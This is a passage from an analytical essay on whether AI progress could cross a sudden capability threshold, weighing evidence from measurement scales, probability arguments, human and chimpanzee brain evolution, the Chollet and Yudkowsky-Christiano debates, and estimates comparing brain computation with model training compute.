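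All this concerns the feedback threshold. The argument from brain size does not depend on the human level being special, since it is compatible with machines having thresholds at other levels. Walsh gives good reasons to distrust anyone who puts the tipping point at the human level without explaining why, but these do not show that there is no tipping point.

### How a choice of measure can create a jump

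Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, yearly scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in base 2. Walsh calls this a quibble and assumes that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists. But it matters for the critical mass argument, because whether growth turns sharply upwards depends on the scale used to measure it.

Hutter shows that a change of scale alone can produce a mathematical singularity. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*, so progress is steady and stops at 1. If we instead score the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score grows without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since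 a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

Rescaling cannot remove every jump, however. If a score really leaps from 20 to 80 without passing through the values between, a continuous scale that keeps the scores in the same order can shrink the gap but not close it. The difference between zero and more than zero can also survive a change of scale, which is one reason magnetisation is such a clear sign of a phase change in iron. AI researchers rarely have such clean data. They test a limited number of models, so there are always gaps between the scores, and a zero may mean only that the test was too hard to detect early progress.

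Pinker makes the more radical objection that there is no single quantity to measure. In his exchange with Aaronson, he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. Hutter accepts a similar definition but describes a formal measure that averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simple ones, and gives a number between 0 and 1. So variety alone does not rule out a single measure. But other weights would give a different curve, and nobody can test a system in every environment.

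Averages also hide detail. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks into one index. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, remarks that a reader of the index's graph sees "a bunch of lines going up". Clark suggests looking instead at what the systems achieved, from passing the bar exam in March 2023 to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This list seems much more dramatic than the graph, though both cover the same progress.

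Neither a smooth index nor a list of achievements settles the matter. If AI systems went from failing completely to passing completely overnight on each of 40 tests, but on 40 different dates, the plain average would rise in steps of 2.5 points and look fairly smooth, even though every gain was abrupt. A list of achievements can make gradual progress look abrupt, because it gives the date on which a system passed a mark but not how close earlier systems came.

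Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, recommend that researchers publish their predictions and choose a varied set of measures before they run an experiment. Other researchers had already made some apparent leaps in arithmetic disappear by changing the scoring rule. A measure chosen in advance must also measure the right thing. For example, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the IQ scores that commentators have given language models effectively meaningless. IQ tests are informative about people because those who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the models' results do not follow the human pattern.

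Proponents can meet this objection by naming a measure beforehand, giving the size of the jump they expect, and explaining why that scale matters. Sometimes practical consequences determine which scale matters. Hutter points out that split seconds often decide winner-takes-all sporting contests, so a tiny gain on almost any scale of ability could make a large practical difference. But in that case the consequences are what change abruptly, so the claim is about an impact threshold.

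### Testing for a threshold that nobody has located

A proponent who does not say where the threshold is can always respond to a failed search by saying it is higher. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make this complaint precise by separating two versions of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems improve as developers spend more compute on training them. The weak version is that test loss, a measure of a model's errors on examples it did not see in training, falls as a power of compute. They report exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute would cut the loss by between about 15 and 55 per cent. Anyone can test this version, and it would be wrong if the loss stopped falling.

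The strong version adds that as errors fall, new abilities will appear suddenly and unpredictably. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify this claim as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Most people interested in the critical mass argument care about the strong version, because a falling error rate would matter little to them if it had no connection with what a system can do.

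Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concludes that what he calls "pulp" singularities are not scientific hypotheses, though he distinguishes them from versions that deserve serious argument. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are better understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change than as disagreements about the technologies. They concentrate on whether human-level AI would transform society, so their diagnosis fits impact thresholds best. It applies less well to whether a larger network can do something that a smaller one cannot, which experiments can settle.

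The usual reply is that not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin partly agree, since things were hot or cold long before anyone invented a thermometer. But searching for a threshold and not finding one is some evidence that there isn't one, and we can use basic probability theory to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that there is one threshold somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, and a 50 per cent chance that there is none. She thinks each order is equally likely to contain it, so each has a 5 per cent chance. Developers then pass through six orders and find no threshold. This rules out possibilities to which she had assigned 30 per cent, leaving 70. The remaining four orders account for 20 of that 70, so her belief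 in a threshold should fall to 20/70, or about 29 per cent. The chance that the next order contains the threshold rises to 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

After *n* orders without a threshold, she assigns a probability of (10 − *n*)/(20 − *n*) to one existing and 1/(20 − *n*) to it lying in the next order.

| Orders of magnitude passed | Chance that a threshold exists | Chance that it lies in the next order |
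|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |

The sceptic is right that uneventful growth makes a threshold much less likely to exist, but the proponent is also right that it gives no reassurance about the next step, which has become slightly more dangerous. After ten orders of magnitude without a threshold, the hypothesis is false.

These results assume that people would notice once a system had crossed the threshold. If their tests could miss it, the claim that a threshold exists is harder to refute. For example, if the tests have only an even chance of detecting a crossing, then after six orders of magnitude with nothing detected, the forecaster should still give a 41 per cent chance that there is a threshold, including about 18 per cent that systems have already passed it.

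The results also depend on the range, which is the part of the objection that a proponent should take most seriously. If the forecaster spreads the same 50 per cent over a hundred orders of magnitude, six uneventful orders reduce her belief only to about 48 per cent. But the chance that the threshold lies in the next order is then about half of one per cent, so she loses most of her reason for urgency. A proponent who wants people to worry about the next few models has to accept that several uneventful ones would count heavily against the claim.

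The calculation cannot justify the forecaster's starting figure of 50 per cent. To justify it, proponents need a case in which growth in something like intelligence brought a change in kind, and they most often cite the human brain.

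## Human and chimpanzee brains as evidence of a threshold

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. The two species' brains have much the same design, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Of all known cases, this one looks most like growth in intelligence crossing a capability threshold.

The human case, however, is a sample of one, so it can show that a change in kind is possible but not how often growth produces one. It is also a biased sample, because only a species that has made the change can ask about it. If a thousand lineages had grown larger brains and only one had developed science, its scientists would still see a growing brain followed by science. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on whether the change was caused by the extra neurons or by something that came along with them, such as language and the knowledge that people pass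 on to one another.

### Counting neurons

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400. Volume alone cannot explain human intelligence, because an African elephant's brain is much larger than a human's. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 4.6-kilogram brain of one adult male elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. But 97.5 per cent of these were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that matters most for language and reasoning, weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had only a third as many neurons.

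| Species | Brain volume | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,350 cm³ | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 cm³ | 28 billion | roughly 3 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,500 cm³ | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

*Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* is the source of the estimated chimpanzee total. The range for the chimpanzee's cortex assumes that it holds 12 to 25 per cent of the brain's neurons, the usual share in mammals according to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. On these figures, an elephant has about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, though its brain is more than ten times as large. That fits the suggestion by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues that human abilities correlate with the number of cortical neurons rather than with brain size or the total number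 of neurons.

Apart from its total number of neurons, the human brain is in most respects an ordinary primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The amounts of grey matter (where the cell bodies are) and white matter (the fibres that connect them) also fit the primate pattern. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is not the highest among primates.

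This is good evidence for the first premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. As *If Anyone Builds It* points out, people have no extra "engineering" module that would account for the moon landings. If evolution had needed to invent a new organ before any animal could do science, growth would be a poor explanation of how humans came to do it.

Experiments on organoids, small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue, suggest how a brain could get bigger without a redesign. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, a 2020 review, cells that give rise to neurons spend 17.5 hours on one phase of division in human organoids and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee ones. The review suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the size of the human brain by prolonging growth before birth.

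Still, the human brain differs from an ape's in its proportions as well as its size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats roughly century-old figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, which put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. If the whole neocortex is three times larger in humans, the prefrontal cortex, which has an important role in planning, is about five times larger. The change in proportions could therefore have mattered as much as the change in size, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

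The counts are also less certain than they look in the table. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that a human brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons, which would be 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate. For the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individual counts ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion, and every study found differences of 100 per cent or more between people.

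That variation makes it harder to argue that the number of cortical neurons is the control parameter. If the people with the lowest counts had ordinary human abilities, the threshold would have to lie in the narrow gap between the elephant's 5.6 billion and the lowest human figure of 7.2 billion. Some of the spread is probably measurement error, and an elephant's neurons may not be equivalent to a person's, but the counts show no sign of a threshold.

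### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If a bigger brain simply improves thinking in general, people should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were still several years from school.

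Each child or ape worked through the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
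|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding of others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, even though children's brains at that age are already much larger than chimpanzees' brains. They did far better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded in favor of what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people and that most of our other mental advantages develop later through those skills.

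The result depends heavily on social learning, which Herrmann and colleagues measured with only three trials. The social average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and the difference was by far the largest in this one. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still a clear lead.

Chimpanzees and children also differed widely on some of the physical tasks, despite tying overall. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. Children were better at judging causes, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a general improvement in thinking.

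A proponent of the threshold argument could also object to the difference in age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared animals that had spent years learning with children who were just beginning. A large brain might show its advantage only after more experience. This objection is reasonable, but it would be hard to credit a later advantage to the brain alone, because children spend the intervening years learning from adults. Social skill also does not seem to need a large brain. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human company.

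### The case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed the cultural explanation furthest. He argues that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to know-how built up over many generations, which is more than anyone could work out alone. European explorers have starved in places where local people had lived well for centuries, because even with their large brains they could not figure out which plants were safe or how to prepare them. Henrich also argues that culture shaped the brain. Once there was plenty worth learning from others, individuals who learned well had more surviving children, and their descendants built up still more knowledge to pass on.

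*Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, a 2022 review, similarly describes brain growth as the product of several cycles that reinforce one another, some within an individual's body and others across generations. If this is right, brain size was partly an effect of the change it is supposed to explain, unlike the temperature of a piece of iron, which an experimenter sets from outside.

The timing also favours culture as the explanation. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills had probably not developed in *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor that lived one to two million years ago and had a brain about twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Brains had reached roughly their present size by 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and steam power about 300 years ago. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence,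 an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much. Most of what now separates us from chimpanzees in practice is techne, and it arrived long after the brain stopped growing.

Yudkowsky replies that the delay was short by evolution's standards. In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he calls 10,000 years an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and says that later mental inventions could come quickly because they needed no new brain hardware. A delay of 200,000 years is only about 3 per cent of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but it is also about 8,000 human generations, which is a long time for minds past the threshold to go without farming. At the very least, a threshold in the brain did not lead directly to technology.

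Culture could have had a threshold of its own. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo points out that if learners copy a skill correctly 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, the chain of people passing it on will be twice as long on average. The average length is 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula that gave the total number of neutrons in a dying chain reaction, but here *k* is the chance of correct copying. The skill reaches an average of 10 people at 90 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent, counting the first person.

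If teachers have several pupils, *k* can exceed 1. Suppose everyone who masters a skill teaches two others. If each pupil has a 45 per cent chance of mastering it, *k* is 0.9 and the skill eventually dies out. With a 55 per cent chance, *k* is 1.1 and the skill can spread indefinitely. A small improvement in learning could therefore let a species accumulate inventions that it would otherwise keep losing.

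This is probably the best version of the threshold argument from human evolution, because it explains why a small change could have had such a large effect. But the threshold is in how well individuals copy one another, and their shared knowledge grows once they pass it, so it looks more like a feedback threshold than a capability threshold. A comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that some skills are easier to teach than others, as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might therefore cross its own threshold at a different time, and the number of skills a group can keep might rise smoothly.

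Other writers put the threshold in learning. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes and rejects one such argument, which does not depend on any claim about brain size. According to this argument, evolution built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could have added them, so training an AI system might produce something inside it that gains abilities much faster than training adds them.

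### Chollet's argument from civilisation

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, used the cultural explanation to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argued that human intelligence is mostly outside our heads, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions, and that a brain is one component of this larger system. As evidence, he said that children who grow up without human company do not acquire language or other human behaviour, and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that a single AI could no more build a better AI than a single person could, because building one takes a civilisation of billions.

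Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found. His most effective answer is that the same reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would lead to a false conclusion. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, surroundings and companions, and the cleverest of them has never built a rocket, but it does not follow that no human can walk on the moon.

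He thinks the gap between an average person and a genius like Einstein is weak evidence of how far minds can differ, because people are all so alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, nor ten thousand times faster. Genetics also limits how much two people can differ. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution could hardly build up an ability that appeared so rarely, so nearly everyone must share any complex ability.

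Yudkowsky compares children who grow up alone to a visual cortex deprived of light in childhood, which does not develop properly. Our ancestors always had light, so evolution never selected for brains that could develop without it. Children have always had other people too. Their dependence on company shows how human brains happen to develop, not that a mind has to get its basic abilities from a society.

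Chollet and Yudkowsky are each partly right. Isolated children show that a human brain is not enough without culture. Herrmann and colleagues provide evidence that the right brain is also necessary, since their apes had grown up in close contact with people and still rarely copied a demonstration. If each is needed to make the other useful, the question of whether human intelligence "really" lies in the brain or in culture has no good answer. Chollet's conclusion about AI also does not follow, because an AI system could use the same books and tools as people.

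Yudkowsky also argues that a machine may not need the accumulated knowledge. Human players built up their understanding of the board game Go over many generations. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, surpassed them in three days. Chollet could fairly reply that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can get all the experience it needs inside a computer. MIRI anticipates this objection and answers that civilisation also learned by a kind of self-play, since it had no outside teacher. But that learning included thousands of years of trying things out in the physical world.

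A disagreement about whether intelligence can be general at all underlies this. Chollet held that every mind is specialised for its own problems, the human mind as much as an octopus's. Yudkowsky replied with a series of rules for predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, and works well only for a coin with that bias. A second, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so its estimate approaches the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67 per cent. If the tosses repeatedly go heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one in three chance of heads, while a person will notice the pattern and predict every later toss.

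The example shows that one method can be more general than another without being good at everything. This counters Chollet's claim that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense. But it does not support a threshold, because generality in the example increases gradually.

Yudkowsky's other argument from biology is that extra brain became more valuable as human ancestors evolved, presumably because the neural "software" was improving. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should stop enlarging them when the benefit of a slightly larger brain no longer outweighs the energy it needs. Yet human ancestors' brains kept growing for several million years. Increasing returns would explain this growth, but so would energy becoming easier to obtain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy constraint that still limits brain size in other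 apes. The fossil record of brain size alone is not enough to tell which happened.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that human abilities appeared suddenly but doubts that this is much evidence about AI. In a 2018 essay that Ngo quotes at length, he argues that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, because these abilities had little to do with which of them succeeded. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at science but that selection did not favour. Later, when conditions changed and these abilities became useful, evolution could improve them quickly.

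Christiano argues more generally that an optimising process tends to improve the measure it optimises smoothly, while other measures can jump suddenly. A comment under Ngo's post gives the example of a student who spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra. Someone who tested only her algebra would see a sudden leap, although she had been learning steadily. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

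In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he thinks we can still learn something about minds from the human case. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also design a nuclear plant. That brain evolved from something like a chimpanzee's with relatively few genetic changes. He concludes that there must be at least one design that gains a great deal of new ability from a small addition. He also complains that Christiano gives a reason to set the human case aside and then treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

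Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument weakens the evidence for a jump without providing any for smoothness. But Yudkowsky's own argument shows only that such a design exists. AI developers might first find designs that are less general but still very useful, as he concedes. The leap may also look larger than it was because the species in between are extinct, which leaves us comparing humans with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky himself calls *Homo erectus* a slightly worse human.

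Ngo questions whether developers will do better than evolution at finding simple improvements. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work. Like evolution, they would then not be selecting directly for usefulness. Ngo puts the chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change at 30 per cent, but stresses that this is a very rough guess.

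He is similarly unsure why no other animal has a culture like ours. He assigns a 45 per cent probability to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not select for cultural skills directly. He assigns 40 per cent to these skills being of little use until a species is nearly human in other ways, and 15 per cent to their being too complex for less capable animals to acquire. If the second explanation is correct, even a process directed at culture from the start might produce a jump.

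In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo proposes a thought experiment to distinguish between these possibilities. Breeders select monkeys over many generations for signs of progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than our ancestors did, because breeders would immediately favour the first traces of teaching or language. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump much like the human one. Human evolution cannot show which of them is right, because it did not select for civilisation.

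## Whether machines resemble brains closely enough for the comparison

Even if extra neurons carried human ancestors over a threshold, this bears on AI only if the mimicry premise holds, which is that machines are enough like brains for growth to affect both in the same way. The premise doesn't specify what kind of likeness is enough. A machine could copy the brain's structure, match its computing power or imitate what people write, and each would justify a different conclusion about thresholds.

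### Copying, matching and imitating

A whole brain emulation would be the machine most like a brain. Engineers would scan a brain, record how its neurons connect, and run a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original did. An emulated human brain would have human abilities, so it would already be past any threshold that our ancestors crossed. Researchers could also emulate a chimpanzee's brain, add neurons a few at a time, and watch for a jump in ability. But a faithful copy of a human brain could do only what the original could, so it would give no reason to expect another threshold above the human level.

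Nobody has emulated a human brain, and memory is an obstacle as well as speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, which Izhikevich did not have, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

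The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on a looser comparison. They forecast when computers would match the brain's computing power, regardless of how the machines worked inside. Both recognised that a fast computer still needs the right software, though Moravec thought that computing power determined the pace of progress. Matching the brain's computing power would show that hardware no longer explains why machines fall short of people. It would support a threshold only if computing power also explained the difference between apes and humans. The jump should then come somewhere between the computing power of a chimpanzee's brain and that of a human brain.

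Language models resemble people in a third way, because they learn to predict text that people wrote. This resemblance arguably makes a repeat of the human transition less likely. If accumulated culture explains much of that transition, a language model trains on the results from the start and doesn't need to repeat the process that produced them. Imitation alone also gives no obvious reason to expect a jump in ability at or beyond the human level.

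Learning to imitate an output can, however, lead a network to build a more useful internal representation. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a 2022 experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later experiment, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes. So a machine's ability to produce what people produce is weak evidence that it works as they do.

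### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second, where an operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step. The method he takes most seriously is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to model the brain's neurons closely enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

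Such numbers come from simple multiplication. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Suppose that each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and that a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

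Another method compares part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, with an artificial system that does a similar job, and scales the result up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does. A third method uses energy. By Rolf Landauer's physical principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ operations a second at less than 10 per cent. He only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

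These are mostly estimates of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. The minimum could be much lower, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient. Carlsmith also warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that his figures assume software that may be very hard to create. In 2020, a chip that could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second cost roughly $10,000. Ten of them would have reached his central figure of 10¹⁵ for about $100,000, but nobody could buy a human-level AI for that price.

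### The crossing point depends on the measure

An AI system also has to be trained, which takes far more arithmetic than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A fairer comparison therefore sets the compute used to train a model against all the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second a brain performs about 10²⁴ in that time. Carlsmith's range gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶.

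Published estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The table compares these figures with those for the brain. Its last row compares the number of connections instead, using the unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

| Measure of the brain | Human figure | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
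|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at 10¹³ operations a second | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| Thirty years at 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| Thirty years at 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 1/55 to 1/550 as many | no figure |

Machines had passed the brain in compute by the time of GPT-4 if the central estimate of the brain's compute is right, and somewhere between GPT-4 and Grok 4 if the highest estimate is. But GPT-4 still had far fewer connections than the brain. A proponent who says that machines will change in kind when they reach the size of a human brain therefore has to choose a measure of size, because whether machines have already reached that point depends on the measure.

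The same difficulty affects the ratio that the argument from brain size depends on. If one step is the 3.5-fold difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, GPT-4 was five and a half steps beyond GPT-2 in parameters, and another three to five would match the number of synapses in a human brain. But estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a span of more than seven steps. If a chimpanzee's brain needs 3.5 times less computing than a human's, the central estimate for the chimpanzee is about 3 × 10¹⁴, well inside the human range. Estimates this rough cannot show whether a machine has the computing power of a chimpanzee or a person, so they cannot locate a threshold between the two.

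Connections are not obviously the better measure. A parameter is one number, while a synapse is a living structure that changes over time, and a model can use the same parameter many times while it processes a sentence. The thirty-year total is questionable too. It leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, and including it would raise the human figure enormously. It also counts the work of controlling a body and staying alive, which a language model doesn't have to do. There may be no way of converting between brains and computers that would make "the same size" a well-defined claim.

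### Two objections from 2015

Neuroscientists have long complained that such comparisons underrate neurons. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015), a professor of biomedical engineering, wrote that futurists had been counting how many transistors make up a brain's worth of neurons. A transistor is a simple switch, but a neuron handles information in a vastly more complicated way. He compared AI with space travel, where rockets improved quickly but the known size of the universe grew even faster, so the destination kept getting farther away. He thought neuroscience would likewise keep revealing complexity that engineers had yet to reproduce.

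Loeb gave no dates, and he granted that networks of simple, "1950s style" neurons would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete. That concession has held up better than the rest of his argument, because developers have built machines that write programs and reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without reproducing the details of real neurons. His comparison assumes that the brain's complexity measures how much work engineers have left, but some of that complexity may only keep cells alive, save energy or repair damage. The comparison still counts against the mimicry premise, because the more neurons differ from the units in a network, the less we can infer from what happened when evolution added more neurons.

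Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made a numerical version of the same complaint in a 2015 blog post. He calculated that a brain performs at least 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, a 2021 reply, argues that he multiplied quantities he should have added. For every neuron, Dettmers in effect paired each synapse with each branch of the neuron's input fibres, and five recent moments at the synapse with five at the branch. But most synapses are not on most branches. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and 50 branches, pairing them all takes 50,000 calculations, whereas handling the synapses and then adding up the results on each branch takes about 1,050. With similar corrections for time and for inactive synapses, the reply lowers his total by a factor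 of about 50,000, but it does not offer its own estimate.

A commenter under the reply found a deeper problem. Even if Dettmers was right about how much computation it takes to simulate a brain, simulation is only one way to get human abilities. To show that human-level AI is out of reach, he needed to show that no other way takes less computation. Another commenter thought his analysis was much more reasonable as a claim about whole brain emulation.

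On paper, computers reached this number about a decade after Dettmers made his estimate. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has the computing capacity of more than a million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so the whole site could perform roughly 10²¹. Dettmers meant 10²¹ as a minimum, however, and chips that have to exchange data rarely run at their peak. Still, he had calculated that supercomputers would reach this figure in 2037 at the earliest, and thought a date after 2080 more realistic.

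He later predicted that physical limits, such as heat and the speed of light, would allow only two more orders of magnitude of improvement. That forecast is harder to judge. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it grows by the ratio between a human and a chimpanzee brain about every 13 months. But much of this growth comes from buying more chips and electricity, so individual chips could still be approaching a limit. Dettmers made the physical case again in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a post from December 2025.

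Power use shows how different computers and brains still are. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists sites that draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as 50 million brains at 20 watts each. On Carlsmith's central figure, 10²¹ operations a second would match the work of a million brains, and on Dettmers's, the work of one. No data centre amounts to a million human minds, or even clearly to one. That is a reason to doubt Dettmers's forecast and the older ones by Moravec and Kurzweil, since all three treat reaching a certain speed as the most important step.

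### Comparing language models with brains

Researchers can also compare models and brains directly. They scan people's brains as they read or listen to a text, give the same text to a language model, and record the activity inside the model at each word. They then fit a simple statistical formula that predicts activity in each small region of the brain from activity in the model. If the formula also predicts well on new passages, the model and that part of the brain are probably responding to some of the same features of language. Researchers call this brain alignment.

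*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) notes that early work relied mostly on people reading or listening passively. Newer studies have also found alignment between models and brains in more active tasks. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports that models predicted activity across much of the cortex both when people spoke and when they listened. The best predictions came from the middle layers, between those that take in the words and those that produce the next one.

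Two models can look equally brain-like overall while resembling different parts of the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes models that researchers had each steered towards one kind of thinking. Each model became the best predictor of the brain system that handles that kind of thinking, and this held for three underlying models and three sets of brain scans. The average score over the whole brain, however, hardly changed.

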